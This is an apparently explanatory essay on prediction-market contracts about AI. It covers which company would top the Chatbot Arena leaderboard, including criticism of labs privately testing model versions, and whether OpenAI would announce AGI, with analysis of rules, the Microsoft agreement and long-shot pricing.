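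Some of the excess could be legitimate if a shared first place counted for both companies, but most of it probably comes from the format. Each question had only 26 to 28 forecasters, and Metaculus scores a forecast against the outcome of its own question. A person who gives Grok too high a chance loses some points, but nobody else can profit from the inconsistency among the four answers.

At those prices, a Polymarket trader could lock in a profit of at least 49 cents by buying one No share on each of the four, and such trades push the total back towards 100%. The Polymarket prices that Mousterou recorded in January 2025 add up to between 101% and 102%.

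Play-money betting corrects inconsistent odds less effectively than real-money betting. In mid-November 2024, Manifold's play-money traders gave OpenAI a 33% chance of keeping an unbroken lead until 1 January and a 48% chance of keeping it until 1 February. The February odds should have been no higher than the January odds, because a lead that lasts until February must also last until January.

Prices that total nearly 100% are consistent with each other but not necessarily accurate. Rescaling the Metaculus forecasts to total 100% would have cut the chance given to ChatGPT, which won, to 53%.

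### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Anonymous testing could also affect the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025, found that some labs tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year.

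A model's measured score depends partly on its real appeal to voters and partly on luck. A lab that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one, so the published score is too high on average. The size of this error is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but their two figures are hard to reconcile. Their summary gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The result depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, so neither figure measures what happened on the real leaderboard.

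The paper's live experiment is better evidence. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also found that the biggest labs received far more of the Arena's data. Google received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. Labs can train on this data, and the researchers found in a test that a training mix with 70% Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

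Arena disputed much of this in its reply:

- It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any lab could test as many versions as capacity allowed.
- It put the benefit of picking the best version at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.
- It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped.
- It objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the training result does not carry over to human votes.

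The last objection is fair, and 11 points is a more believable estimate than 100. The overlapping margins are a weaker defence, because a lab that picks its best score is exploiting random variation. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena skipped this point in its first response. He also called the study "quite a salty paper", since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely its model appeared.

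Even Arena's figure of eleven points is large for someone betting on rank, since it nearly equals Google's lead in December 2024. If a model were released just before the deadline, new votes would have little time to correct a lucky score. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the rank of Gemini-Exp-1206, which stayed first for a month while new votes came in. Singh and colleagues suspect that Google was testing several versions at once in late 2024, because it took first place twice within eight days. That is plausible, but their direct count of private models begins in January 2025.

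New votes also don't remove the advantage a model gains from being tuned to voters' tastes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference, different from the one it released to the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that ranked near the top, and that the released model was "further down".

A trader could therefore believe that OpenAI had the most capable models and still sensibly bet on Google, because the bet depended on which company would release a model before the deadline and how hard it had worked to please Arena voters. The 83% price for Gemini in January 2025 was a forecast about the leaderboard, not about which company had the best AI.

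### How the rules changed

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists. The Arena offers an adjustment called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and removes that effect from the scores. Gemini-Exp-1114 fell from first place to fourth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings*. The December contract's rules did not mention style control, but this made no difference because Gemini-Exp-1206 was first with or without it.

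By February 2025 the rules required style control to be off, as Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the top AI model on February 28?* shows. The Arena later turned style control on by default, and Polymarket listed a separate contract for December 2025 that used the scores with style control on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* preserves that contract.

Polymarket also began to name companies instead of models. Polymarket Explorer's *Will another model be the top AI model on January 31?* already has the new wording, in which "Google" beats "xAI" in a tie. Google also comes before OpenAI alphabetically, so the tie-break that had favoured OpenAI in December now favoured Google.

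The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* decide the winner by rank, then by unrounded score, then by alphabetical order, with style control off. Putting rank first changes little, because under Chiang and colleagues' definition the model with the highest score always has rank one, since no other model's margin can lie entirely above its own. Using unrounded scores matters more, because it makes a tie, and therefore a payout decided by alphabetical order, very unlikely.

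That contract had attracted only $10,000 and 89 traders by June 2026. Shorter-term bets were far more popular. A contract that month on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June stood at 89% with $1.86 million in volume, nearly eight times the total for the December 2024 ChatGPT contract.

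## Betting on whether OpenAI would announce AGI

On 30 December 2023 Polymarket opened a contract on whether OpenAI would announce by the end of 2024 that it had created AGI. An announcement by "an official representative of the company" also counted. According to Struct's copy of the rules, the outcome would be decided mainly on official information from OpenAI, though a consensus of credible reporting could also be used. The rules included no definition of AGI, no test for a model to pass and no outside judge. OpenAI made no such announcement, and the contract resolved No.

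The market's 3,032 traders made 12,023 transactions, for a volume of about $907,000. The biggest winner made about $47,000 on No in 59 days, according to PolyCoach. The biggest loser put about $31,000 into Yes in seven trades and lost all of it. Another wallet traded Yes 230 times over 321 days and lost $25,000.

No dated price history survives, but the winners' profits limit what they could have paid. The biggest winner traded $114,000 in total. Even if all of that went on No shares, the shares brought in $161,000, and each share could pay at most a dollar. The average purchase therefore cost at most 71 cents (114 ÷ 161), which puts Yes at 29 cents or more. The second-biggest winner made $25,000 on $45,000 of trading, which by the same reasoning puts Yes at 36 cents or more. These limits hold only if PolyCoach captured all of the wallets' purchases, and they don't show when the purchases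 happened. Yes seems to have cost around 30 cents or more at some point, compared with a tenth of a cent in the last trades.

### Announcing AGI and building it

OpenAI could have announced AGI after building it, or without having built it. The chance of an announcement is the sum of the two routes:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

"AGI" here means a system that would meet some standard independent of OpenAI's own label. The price reflects only the total probability of an announcement, and traders with very different views of AI can agree on that price. The numbers below are invented.

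| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that OpenAI builds AGI this year | 2% | 7% |
| Chance of an announcement if it does | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of an announcement if it doesn't | 3% | 0.5% |
| Total chance of an announcement | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Chance that an announced AGI is real | 25% | 88% |

Both traders would value a Yes share at about four cents, though B thinks AGI is more than three times as likely as A does. If OpenAI announced AGI, A would think it was probably hype, while B would probably believe it.

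The price can also be too low as a forecast of AGI, because a lab may build a system well before announcing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. If OpenAI had built AGI in the autumn of 2024 and tested it for as long before announcing it, the contract would have resolved No.

### Remarks that came close

Unlike the GPT-5 announcement contracts, the AGI contract did not exclude interviews and unofficial remarks, so a plain statement by Altman on a podcast or social media could have counted as an announcement. In September 2023, three months before the contract opened, Altman wrote on Reddit that AGI had "been achieved internally", then edited the comment to say it was a joke. A similar joke in 2024 could have led to a dispute and a vote by UMA token holders.

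The clearest claim of AGI in 2024 came from Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who did not have the authority to make it for the company. On 6 December he posted on X that in his opinion OpenAI had already achieved AGI, and that o1 made this even clearer. His standard was a system better than most people at most tasks, which is looser than OpenAI's own definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not adopt his view, so No was the right answer for the contract.

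Two weeks later, at an official event, OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. OpenAI did not call o3 AGI, and François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote that he did not think it was. One user thought the presentation might count for a Manifold question with looser wording, *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*. It did not count under Polymarket's rules, because a test score is not an announcement of AGI.

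Altman was clearly an official representative, but his serious remarks were about the future. At a New York Times conference on 4 December 2024, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less than they thought. In January 2025, too late for the first contract, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The post did not settle the 2025 contract either, because he did not claim that OpenAI had already built it.

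### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI had an unusual commercial reason to care about the term "AGI". Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI executives saw the clause as a path to a better contract. That made it more plausible that OpenAI would announce AGI before reaching it.

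Other facts made an announcement less likely. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money and computing power, and the Financial Times reported in December 2024 that it was considering dropping the clause to attract more investment. On 26 December The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so it could not have used the clause soon, however capable its models were.

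In the comments on Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one user wrote that the profit test probably put a declaration a few years away. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI for the question to resolve Yes. The second user was right about the rules, and the same point applies to Polymarket's contract. The profit test governed Microsoft's rights and did not stop Altman from using the word in public, but it removed one of the main reasons for using it early.

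In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised the agreement. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run to 2032, including models built after AGI. Both changes made a false declaration less useful to OpenAI, but Polymarket's test still required only an announcement.

### Why a few cents can persist

A Yes price can stay at a few cents for most of a year partly because betting on No ties up money. A No share bought for 95 cents in January returns 5.3% by the end of December if No wins. One-year US Treasury bills yielded between about 4% and a little over 5% in 2024, with no risk of a surprise announcement or a bad ruling. Polymarket paid no interest on positions that year, so even a trader who was sure of No had little reason to push the Yes price lower.

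In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) model a share's price as its chance of winning multiplied by a discount for the wait. If traders want a 5% annual return, a dollar due in a year is worth 95.2 cents today. A No price of 95 cents then implies a 99.8% chance of No (0.95 × 1.05) and about a 0.2% chance of Yes. The discount shrinks as the deadline approaches. For a trader certain of No, the break-even price of Yes falls from 4.8 cents with a year left to 2.4 cents with six months left and 0.4 cents with one month left. The Yes price can therefore fall over the year even if traders' beliefs don't change.

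Their best-known example is a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which No traded at around 96 cents for months. They also estimated the discount from contracts whose outcome seemed nearly certain, and found that traders wanted 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Among shares priced at 90 cents or more, those with longer to run were more underpriced, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. Some of the rest could be real doubt about the outcome, which is hard to separate from impatience.

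Correcting an overpriced long shot also takes more capital than creating one. At a Yes price of five cents, the buyer of Yes ties up five cents per share and the buyer of No ties up 95, which is 19 times as much. In some multi-outcome groups, Polymarket lets traders exchange a set of No shares for cash and Yes shares in the remaining outcomes, which frees much of the money early. The AGI contract was not part of such a group, so its No buyers had to sell their shares or wait for the contract to resolve.

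*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) found a small effect in simulated markets where language models were the traders. Prices for events two years away differed from those for events four days away by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in theory and 4.7 to 10.9 points in an older study of the betting site Intrade. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. But language models tend to trade more rationally than people do, and the simulation lacked keen buyers of long shots, so it is a poor guide to a market that may have many of them.

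### Do long shots cost too much?

People who bet on horses have long overpaid for long shots, and several studies have looked for the same habit on Polymarket. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) calculated what every purchase up to March 2026 would have earned if the buyer had held the shares until the market resolved. Purchases below ten cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. The long-shot figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

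The result also depends on how the contracts are weighted. Long shots lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight, but gained 4.1% when the researchers combined related contracts into events and gave each event equal weight. Events with many contracts pulled the per-contract average down. In technology, the category closest to AI, long shots lost 20.7% with equal weight per contract and 18.9% per dollar spent, though the true loss per dollar could be zero. If five-cent shares lose 20% on average, they win about 4% of the time, so the correction for an AI long shot at that price would be around one cent.

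*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits, mostly by posting offers and letting others accept them. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, describes an earlier version of the paper, which found that buyers of long shots tended to lose even though prices matched outcomes well. Events priced at 30 cents, for example, happened about 30% of the time. Both can be true because an error of a fraction of a cent is a large percentage of the price when a share costs almost nothing. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's pooled data, the average long shot was overpriced by only 0.23 cents.

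Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther reached a similar conclusion, according to Investment Officer. They found that Polymarket's prices were good estimates overall but that users traded Yes too much. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that the size of such errors varies with a contract's subject and the time left before it resolves, so no single correction fits every contract.

It is less clear that tied-up money causes the overpricing. If it did, long shots should lose less in groups where traders can reuse their money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the reverse, a loss of 25.8% per dollar in those groups and 9.8% elsewhere. However, they compared different events, and groups such as elections may attract more people who enjoy long shots. Gebele and Matthes compared near-certain shares at the same distance from the deadline and found them closer to a dollar in such groups, as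 their theory predicts. This tests the cost of waiting more directly, but people who enjoy long shots could still explain much of the overpricing.

### The contracts for 2025 and 2026

Polymarket repeated the question for 2025, and that contract drew about $358,000 and resolved No. The 2026 contract has the same wording apart from the date. An archived copy of Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows a price of 14% and a volume of $68,632 in mid-May 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* has the latest archived price, which was 12% in early June, with volume at $78,000.

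The price could have fallen from 14% to 12% without any particular news. If the daily chance of an announcement had stayed the same, the passage of about two weeks would have lowered the price to about 13%. One small order could explain the rest. Orrery shows that on one day in May the price rose by half a cent while only $10 changed hands.

The interest traders give up while waiting for the contract to settle explains only a small part of the price. At 5% a year, a No share that was certain to pay out would have been worth about 97 cents in early June, so adjusting for interest lowers the implied chance of an announcement from 12% to about 9.5%. Polymarket has also paid 4% a year on some long-running positions since September 2025, which would make the adjustment smaller if it covered this contract. Unlike the last few cents of the 2024 contract's price, most of the 2026 price must come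 from belief in an announcement or a taste for long shots.

A series with several deadlines gives a rough idea of when traders expected the announcement. An undated listing, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, shows 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If OpenAI had announced nothing by the start of 2027, the chance of an announcement that year would be 13% (11 ÷ 85). If it had still announced nothing by the start of 2028, the chance over the next two years would be 24%, or again about 13% a year. Traders seem to have had no strong view about which of these years was more likely.

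Kalshi's question about any company had much higher odds. Another undated listing, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, shows 71% before 2030. The company has to state outright that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "near-AGI" do not count. That wording would settle most arguments about executives' hints. It would not make the announcement more reliable, and a firm with a weaker model and a greater need for publicity could announce first.
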